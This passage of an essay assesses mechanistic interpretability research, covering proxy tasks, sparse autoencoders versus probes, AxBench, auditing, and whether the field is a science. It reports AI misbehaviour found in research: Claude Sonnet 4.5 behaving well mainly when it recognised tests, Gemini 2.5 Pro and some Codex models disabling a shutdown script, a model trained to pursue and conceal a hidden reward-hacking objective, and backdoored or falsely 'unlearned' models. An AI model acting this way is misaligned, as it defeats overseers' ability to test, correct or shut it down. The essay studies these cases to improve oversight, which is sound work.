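*Media Monitor* does not define Hilton's percentage, but two months earlier, in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) described a demanding standard. Hilton asks what it would mean to understand a leading model's computation completely, and proposes an intermediate target. Researchers should be able to estimate a model's loss by reasoning from its weights, without running it on samples, at least as accurately as someone who uses the same amount of computation for sampling. The same standard can be applied to accuracy. If a network is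 right 99% of the time, testing it on 10,000 random inputs gives that figure to within about 0.1 percentage points. An explanation would have to give an estimate at least as precise with the same amount of computation.

Hilton applies this to networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. He reports that it can be surprisingly hard even at this size. If "understand" means something like this, a figure below 0.01% is easy to believe, since 0.01% of a trillion parameters is 100 million.

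Descriptions in English do not specify how strongly each neuron fires or how the effects combine, so they could not meet Hilton's target as they stand. Tigges and colleagues' test supplies the missing numbers for one neuron at a time. A test that replaced every neuron's activation with a prediction would much better measure how much of a model the descriptions explain, but it would also be much harder to pass, since each layer would receive the errors of all the layers before it.

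## Judging the programme by what it lets people do

Researchers can also judge interpretability by whether it lets people do things they otherwise couldn't, such as detecting lies in a model's output or finding the cause of a failure. Such a success counts in favour of interpretability only if simpler methods would have failed.

In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that guessed from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it had learned to rely on gender. The researchers used SAE features to find and remove the information about gender, and the classifier then did much better on biographies of female professors and male nurses. But deleting gendered words such as "she" from the text also worked well, so the task didn't require finding the SAE features, even though they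 did carry information about gender.

### Distant goals and proxy tasks

Google DeepMind built its pragmatic approach around this kind of comparison. Researchers start with a "North Star", a goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence. Because the goal concerns future models, they can rarely test it directly, so they choose a proxy task on a current model. For example, if the goal is to evaluate future models that can tell when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to make a current model act as if it were not being tested. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

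The team then tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or training a probe. It develops a new method only if these fail. Curiosity can still guide a project, but the team tries to check after about two weeks whether the work has produced anything testable.

The rule came out of the team's work on SAEs. For the first half of 2024, the team tried to make SAEs more accurate without using more features at a time. Nanda admits to learning little from this, because nobody knew what a more accurate SAE would let people do.

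A proxy task is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to maximise it. The DeepMind team's example is a lie detector that works only when a model internally acknowledges that it is about to lie. If 95 of the 100 lies in a benchmark come with such an acknowledgement, the detector catches 95% of them, but it would miss every lie by a model that plans its deception more carefully. *Balancing rigor and utility: a review of a pragmatic vision*, which is mostly favourable, argues that this risk applies to the whole approach. DeepMind's remedy is to keep looking for ways in which success at the task could fail to bring progress towards the goal, and to replace the task when they find one. This remedy depends heavily on the researchers' judgement, since nobody can measure progress towards the goal itself.

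### Two cases where simple methods were enough

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team responded by steering. They compared the model's activations *h* on prompts that suggested a test with those on prompts that suggested a real user, then subtracted the difference as the model ran:

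$$v = \text{average}(h_{\text{test}}) - \text{average}(h_{\text{real}}), \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

The number α sets the steering strength. When the model was less aware of being tested, the measured rate rose to roughly 8%.

Neither SAEs nor any detailed account of the model's mechanisms did better than this subtraction. Rewriting the tests would have been difficult, because the model could recognise text written by a language model. The case is therefore good evidence that access to a model's internals is useful, though nobody had to work out how the model recognises a test. The 8% is less certain, because the subtracted direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case the steering itself would have caused some of what the tests measured. DeepMind's researchers doubt that this happened but think it is important to check.

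Researchers did not need access to the internals of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to investigate why it resisted being shut down while it solved maths problems. The model could prevent the shutdown by disabling a script, and sometimes did so even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning pointed to confusion about which instruction took priority, and a clearer prompt ended the resistance.

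A strong drive for self-preservation would probably have persisted under the new wording, so the result counts against the most alarming explanation. It doesn't rule out a weak drive, which a clear order might have overridden. DeepMind's explanation may also not apply to other models. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. DeepMind's team speculates that models specialised for coding treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but it couldn't investigate this because it had no access to the models' internals.

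### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind (2025) also tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task close to real monitoring. They had expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training examples and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than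 on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. After these and similar results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

One task might have suited SAEs badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 datasets, including under difficult conditions such as very few examples, incorrect labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on SAE features did better on some datasets, but if two methods are equally good, each will do better about half the time by chance. The researchers therefore tested whether someone choosing between several kinds of probe would get better results if SAE probes were among the options. They found no consistent improvement.

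SAEs also seemed useful for finding badly labelled data and misleading correlations, until the researchers got similar results without them. They write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results "initially tricked" them, and that the advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a better baseline. They had wanted SAEs to win, which makes their negative results more convincing.

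The broadest comparison is AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025. They took hundreds of concepts from the labels of SAE features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and tried to detect each concept in text and to steer the models towards it. A language model graded every steered answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept (*c*), for how well it followed the user's instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The score is the harmonic mean:

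$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any grade is 0, the score is 0. An answer that mentions a bridge in every line but ignores a request for a soup recipe therefore scores 0. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5.

The table shows the average results. The detection score is the chance that a method rates a text containing the concept above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

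| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model in a prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Christopher Potts, who worked on AxBench, cites it in *Methodological disaster zone* as a case where SAEs lost even to simple baselines. In the last two rows, choosing features with labelled examples nearly removed the gap in detection, which suggests that much of the problem there was labels that described the features poorly. It didn't help with steering, probably because a feature that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily make the model produce it. Dana Arad and colleagues later chose features by their effect on the output, which made steering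 with SAEs two to three times as effective as before, and competitive with trained methods.

Prompting steers models better than other methods partly because the concepts are ordinary topics that a model will readily write about when asked. It would probably work less well on a model that has inferred it may be in a test, since a denial in the prompt gives it no reason to conclude otherwise.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

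In all of these comparisons, the researchers knew in advance which concept they were looking for. Nanda thinks SAEs are worse than probes and steering in that situation but good at suggesting explanations that nobody had expected. To test this, researchers need tasks in which investigators don't know what they are looking for.

Marks and colleagues designed one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of earning high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and it also exploited some that it had encountered only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal the objective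 when asked.

Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

The successful teams also had the data, so their success doesn't show that looking inside the model was decisive. A small share of the data was made up of the suspicious documents, and Marks and colleagues found that searching the data by meaning was a strong baseline. To separate the two advantages, researchers would have to give some teams only the weights and others only the data. They would also need many more teams, since a single result in each group could easily reflect the team's skill.

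AI agents make this kind of experiment easier to repeat, because researchers can run the same audit many times and change only the tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool for turning activations into text this way, and found that agents with the tool beat the baselines on an automated auditing benchmark.

Auditors can use neurons too. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the retrained models misbehaved when given a trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated text. The comparison helped an auditor find these hidden behaviours. It requires a copy of the model from before the problem arose, which developers usually have but outside auditors may not.

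Shone and Dunlap, who steered models with neurons about as well as trained methods do, also used neurons to detect harmful text. An AI agent or a simple search chose the neurons, using descriptions of what made them fire and what they added to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The appropriate baseline for detection therefore depends on whether the researcher has labelled examples. When a new kind of misuse appears and nobody has collected examples, researchers cannot yet train a classifier, and neurons may be the best choice.

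### Do task scores reward understanding?

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects to judging interpretability research by task scores. One concern is that researchers will pursue scores instead of understanding. Another is that looking inside a model takes extra work, which competitors who only use prompts avoid. Interpretability researchers may therefore lose on the task while also giving up projects that would have taught them something. The essay recommends committing either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

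The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built is an example of the problem. It helps auditors, so researchers who cared only about the auditing score would have little reason to make its descriptions traceable to parts of an activation.

Google DeepMind's team had already answered part of the objection. A proxy task can be a comparison between tools, but it can also be a prediction about how a change inside the model will alter its behaviour, provided the result could prove the prediction wrong. The team says that researchers proposing a new method must compare it with baselines, while those proposing an explanation mainly need to make non-trivial predictions. One of the team's examples is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, as its researchers did in the shutdown case.

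This reply allows for only some kinds of understanding. DeepMind's researchers also want the explanation to matter for safety, and they demand a stronger justification for work on toy models and on small language models such as GPT-2 small. Many of the field's most detailed explanations are of those models. The account of the adding network correctly predicted which frequencies the network needs, but it would be hard to connect to a safety goal.

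According to the DeepMind team, Lindsey finds tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and worries about focusing on them too much. Lindsey's team prefers to pick an interesting behaviour and try many tools on it until they understand it. They investigated Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests in this way, and that work is one of DeepMind's best examples even though Lindsey's team doesn't follow DeepMind's rules closely. The DeepMind team thinks that this group of five has unusual strengths and that most researchers need firmer limits. Lindsey has since moved the group further towards research that could help safety work within 18 months, so the two teams now disagree more about methods than about goals.

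Some benefits also arrive too late for a check after two weeks. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts lists cases in which understanding a network led people to build better ones. One began with induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Researchers working on state space models, an alternative to transformers, used a task based on induction heads and found that their models were bad at recalling earlier tokens. They designed a new model, H3, to fix this. The people who first described induction heads were not trying to improve state space models, and no proxy task they chose would have measured that benefit. Such examples show that research driven by curiosity is sometimes useful, but we can't work out how often from a list of successes.

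### What control proves

When changing part of a model changes its behaviour as intended, this proves that the part *can* influence the behaviour. The model may not use that part in the same way without the intervention. In the earlier patching example, a diagonal direction could make a model answer in French although the model never used that direction to represent French.

How researchers found the direction also matters. If they searched for one that makes a model output "I don't know", its success shows only that the search worked. DeepMind's researchers got stronger evidence by using SAEs to look for features that distinguish names familiar to a model from unfamiliar ones. They chose the features without considering whether the model would decline to answer. When they amplified a feature for unfamiliar names, the model started to decline questions about familiar people. The features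 could easily have had no such effect, so this supports the explanation that the model uses them to detect whether it has information about a person.

Successful edits can be misleading as well, because a model may not have stored a fact in the layer where an edit changes it. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues used a standard patching method to locate facts in a language model, then tried to change the facts by editing different layers. The locations they found were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit.

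A failed attempt to control a model is just as hard to interpret. Backup heads may take over from the part a researcher removes, or the explanation may be right but the tool too crude. For example, a steering vector that adds the same amount at every word could disrupt a mechanism that operates at only one word.

"Unlearning" methods are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and developers often check them with multiple-choice questions. Shone and Dunlap examined models that scored lower on such questions after unlearning for cybersecurity. In most cases the training seemed to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, through a mechanism resembling a backdoor, and examining the models' neurons helped to show how. A developer who relied on the test scores could release such a model believing the knowledge was gone.

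## Whether the field has the marks of a science

A field's usefulness does not determine whether it is a science. We can judge whether interpretability is a science by the standards of three philosophers. Karl Popper asked whether observations could refute a field's claims, Thomas Kuhn asked whether its members share problems and methods, and Imre Lakatos asked whether it keeps making new predictions that succeed.

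### Claims that an experiment could refute

Popper held that no number of successful tests can prove a scientific hypothesis, though a failed test can refute it, as *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) recounts. A scientific claim therefore has to rule something out. Olah and colleagues argued in 2020 that claims about circuits do this, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights.

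Several of the field's specific claims have faced a real chance of failing:

| Claim | What would count against it | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| The adding network relies on five frequencies | It still adds well without them | It did worse than if it had given every answer equal probability |
| GPT-2 small finds "Mary" by ruling out repeated names | Repeating "Mary" causes no extra errors | Errors rose from 0.7% to 23% |
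| Classifiers built on SAE features cope better with unfamiliar prompts | Ordinary probes do just as well | Ordinary probes did better |
| One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats and cars, though not to anything they share | A shared pattern excites it | Cammarata reported a V shape common to both |

The last claim comes from *Zoom In*, which said explicitly that the neuron was not detecting some subtle common feature. Cammarata co-wrote the paper and contradicted the claim six years later.

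The field's broadest claim, that people can divide any trained network into parts they understand, is much harder to refute. A failed attempt proves little, because another division might work. To make the claim refutable, its supporters would have to specify how long an explanation may be and how accurately it must predict. Hilton's target, which compares an explanation's estimates with those from sampling, has roughly this form.

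### Does the field have a paradigm?

Kuhn used "paradigm" for the concepts, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. In "normal science", scientists use their paradigm to solve puzzles. Puzzles that resist solution, called anomalies, can build up until the community enters a crisis and adopts a new paradigm. A field that has never had a paradigm is pre-paradigmatic, and its researchers gather facts almost at random.

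In 2020, Olah and colleagues found Kuhn's description of pre-paradigmatic fields "eerily reminiscent of interpretability today". Researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. Some wanted to judge results by benchmarks, and others by whether explanations helped users. Olah's group proposed studying a network as biologists study an organism and judging claims about it by whether they are true. Williams and colleagues note that people still often call the field pre-paradigmatic.

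*mech interp lacks good paradigms* illustrates the problem with a joke about a researcher who has good data on entropy but lacks the concept needed to make sense of it. The researcher sees that the quantity goes up when a system gets warmer, but also when two gases mix, and decides that it must be polysemantic.

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, replies that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were already looking for the images that most excited a neuron, and neuroscientists cool or burn parts of the brain for much the same reason that interpretability researchers ablate parts of a network. Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. In the first, from about 2012, researchers showed that networks contain interpretable structure, but they could not deal with polysemantic neurons. In the second,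 from 2022, they used superposition and sparse dictionaries to deal with those neurons. Sharkey thought this second wave had entered a crisis by 2025, because researchers could not explain feature splitting or even define a feature satisfactorily.

Sharkey concedes that the answer depends on one's point of view, and that the field may well be pre-paradigmatic if treated as a branch of machine learning. One reader suggested that the term fits because the field has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter. Talk of a crisis may also partly reflect the field's culture. Potts observes in *Methodological disaster zone* that researchers who refine language models after their initial training learned that some of their breakthroughs came from contaminated data, and simply carried on.

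Researchers now share problems, such as the Mary and John task, and methods, such as activation patching. They still disagree about the basic parts of a network, but this alone need not prevent normal science. *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) explains that physicists can keep solving puzzles without agreeing on what quantum mechanics implies about reality, as long as their shared methods work. But physicists agree on what counts as a successful calculation. Interpretability researchers don't agree on what counts as success, since Gao wants stricter tests of explanations and Google DeepMind's team wants practical results.

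Some interpretability researchers think it is too early to settle on a standard. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argue that people in a young field do not yet know which statistics to trust, and that a number can hide the complexity they are trying to study. *Zoom In* makes a similar point with the discovery of cells, which came from looking through a microscope and drawing what was there.

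Potts has some sympathy with this but worries that without benchmarks, popular groups get attention whatever they do, while outsiders have to keep justifying their assumptions. Potts, who began in linguistics, mentions a running joke there that Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program is still a "program" after more than 30 years. Potts proposes making benchmarks cheap enough to replace often. AxBench took a few months and very little money, so a large company could produce new ones constantly. This would allow comparisons without committing the field to any one measure, although somebody would still have to decide which results mattered.

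### The record of predictions

Lakatos judged whole research programmes over time. In his account, each programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members won't give up, surrounded by a protective belt of hypotheses that they can change. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) gives the example of Uranus, which did not follow its expected orbit. Astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and other astronomers found Neptune close to the predicted position. A programme is progressive if changes to the belt lead to new predictions that succeed, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

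Interpretability researchers have not agreed on a hard core, so any reconstruction is an interpretation. A plausible candidate is the assumption that people can divide trained networks into understandable parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to this in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. The protective belt would then include the hypotheses that features are directions, that networks store them in superposition, and that sparse dictionaries can recover them.

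Olah and colleagues drew the line between core and belt differently. They wrote that the failure of universality would not be completely fatal to research on circuits, "unlike the first two claims". One of those two was that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. But researchers have since questioned that claim without leaving the field, which is a reason to put features in the protective belt. Sharkey, for instance, suggests treating mechanisms in the weights as the fundamental units instead.

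The field's best advance prediction is about animal brains. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. The researchers had not expected to find them. *Zoom In* reports that some neuroscientists suggested brains might contain similar detectors, and says that confirming such a prediction would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

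Ding, Tran and colleagues found neurons much like this in mice (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026). They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording from thousands of neurons, then trained a network overnight to predict each neuron's responses. They used the network to design 20 images for each neuron that were as different from one another as possible but should all excite it. When they showed these images to the same mice, the neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as to their single best image, compared with the 85% the network had predicted.

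For many neurons, these images had a fixed pattern in one area, while the other area could contain any piece of a particular texture. About 77% of the neurons preferred finer detail in the textured area. Ding and colleagues conclude that this arrangement "closely parallels" the detectors in artificial networks and may help mice see the edges of objects.

This is a success, though a fairly loose one, because the 2020 suggestion did not name a species or specify a test. The two groups also had some contact, as *Zoom In* thanks Sophia Sanborn for discussing its connections with neuroscience, and she co-wrote the mouse study. The result supports universality only for one simple visual feature, so it is little evidence about language models.

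The superposition hypothesis, that networks store features as overlapping directions, also led to the prediction that a sparse dictionary should be able to separate those features. From 2022 researchers used such dictionaries to find many directions that looked meaningful. But dictionaries later yielded such directions in random networks too, and the prediction that dictionaries would lead to better classifiers failed.

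Much of the work on SAEs went into repairing the method, for example so that it would stop underestimating how strongly features were present. The repairs were sensible engineering, but they led to hardly any new predictions about networks. This part of the programme seems to be degenerating by Lakatos's test, though the successful experiment with features for unfamiliar names is an exception.

The discovery of backup heads in GPT-2 small is a better example of how to handle an unexpected result. Wang and colleagues could have used self-repair as an excuse, but they explained the anomaly by finding the backup heads, much as astronomers explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by finding Neptune.

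### Two readings of the return to neurons

The return to treating neurons as the basic parts of a network could show that the field corrects its own mistakes. Cammarata helped find the best-known evidence for superposition, then publicly rejected it and retrained the network in question to test a different explanation. Cammarata presented the result as a working hypothesis. Within weeks, other researchers had measured neurons in current models, and one of them had found weaknesses in the first measurements.

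The unfavourable reading is that researchers worked for years from an assumption nobody had properly tested. InceptionV1 was public, so anyone could have checked whether later neurons recovered the car feature from the dog neurons. Meanwhile, researchers spent heavily on sparse autoencoders, which many of them needed only if networks really did mix features in this way. Potts estimates that reproducing one public collection, Google's Gemma Scope, would cost more than $200,000 in training compute.

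Calling the assumption untested is a little unfair, because researchers had shown that small networks can store features in superposition, and neurons in early language models did look very hard to interpret. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* pointed out that polysemantic neurons had other possible explanations, and the field had no experiment on a real network that could tell the explanations apart. The unfavourable reading therefore fits the years of heavy investment in SAEs better, though the favourable one fits the response in 2026.

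Cammarata's replacement hypothesis needs the same kind of test. If neurons gain new meanings by branching out from old ones, researchers should be able to predict some of what a neuron will respond to at the end of training from what it responds to midway through.

### Research practice and replication

Critics complained about the field's methods well before this reversal. In 2023 Tilman Räuker, Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed research on the inner workings of networks, and Casper followed with a series of essays. They objected to hand-picked examples, toy models and a lack of comparisons between methods. Benchmarks such as AxBench and MIB have since greatly improved the comparisons. The other two complaints are still partly justified, because many of the most detailed explanations are of very small networks or of prompts on which the method happened to work.

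The division between research communities made these problems worse. Potts says that for about ten months from May 2024, many people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing, although SAEs had had limited success. Negative evaluations had little effect until influential insiders began to agree with them. Researchers had also overlooked earlier work. A group had applied SAEs to word representations in 2017, and neuroscientists had been discussing neurons with mixed meanings since perhaps 1998. Sharkey thinks knowing this literature would have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount.

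Anyone with the weights and the code can replicate an experiment exactly, but it is harder to find out whether the result depends on arbitrary choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined this by varying how researchers search for a circuit, including the type of ablation, the prompts and the measure of success, using only options from published work. Circuits of the same size differed less than random ones did, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42, but their agreement in function was close to chance. The study used only one model and one task, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

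Controls can be unstable too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared ablating selected attention heads with ablating random ones. In Pythia 1B, ablating the first random set raised the measured rate from 4% to 36%. Eight more random sets gave an average of only 8%, so the first had been highly unusual. In two other models, the first set was fairly typical. It is therefore worth running a control several times before drawing a conclusion from it.

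Some newer methods are designed to be stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeated its search 40 times for each of 100 image categories. On average, two circuits for the same category shared about 97% of the parts that appeared in either. This is a large improvement on methods whose circuits vary substantially between runs, but consistent results can still be wrong.

Ideally, a finding about one network should hold for others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that most developers do not release copies of a model trained from different random starting points, and recommends open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks develop during training, cites a project that trained hundreds of small models to check whether particular attention patterns accompanied particular behaviour.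 It also warns that neurons in image networks that respond to a single category turned out to be a side effect of training, though they had once looked like a promising way to understand these networks.

AI agents now make it much easier to repeat experiments, and they have described and tested large numbers of neurons. They can also produce unreliable research faster. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) used an automated evaluator to rerun interpretability studies that other agents had written. The studies failed 60% of the checks on whether their code ran properly and 27% of those on consistency. In one case the agent had reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit, but the evaluator got 0.72. That difference is small, and agents have improved since February 2026. The evaluator may be the more lasting benefit, because human reviewers rarely have time to rerun a study's code.

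### Science or engineering?

Casper's essays suggested judging interpretability as an engineer would, by whether its tools help people find and fix problems in networks. Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach is similar. On this view, it matters much less whether the field has a paradigm or its hypotheses about features are true. Engineers improved steam engines for more than a century before physicists had a good theory of heat. Similarly, Anthropic could make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested without knowing how the model recognised a test.

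If interpretability is engineering, its worst failing was the lack of comparisons with simpler methods, and the most important kind of replication is showing that a tool still works on the next model. Researchers would also have less reason to study toy networks, and the discovery in mice would hardly count as progress.

The comparison with engines doesn't hold for some of the field's aims. An engineer can run an engine until it fails and then build a stronger one. Developers can't safely do this with a model that might cause a catastrophe, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may never fail during testing. As Gao argued, they need to know why their tools work. Engineering standards may be enough for diagnosing a fault that has already appeared, but showing that a model is safe also depends on the science being correct.
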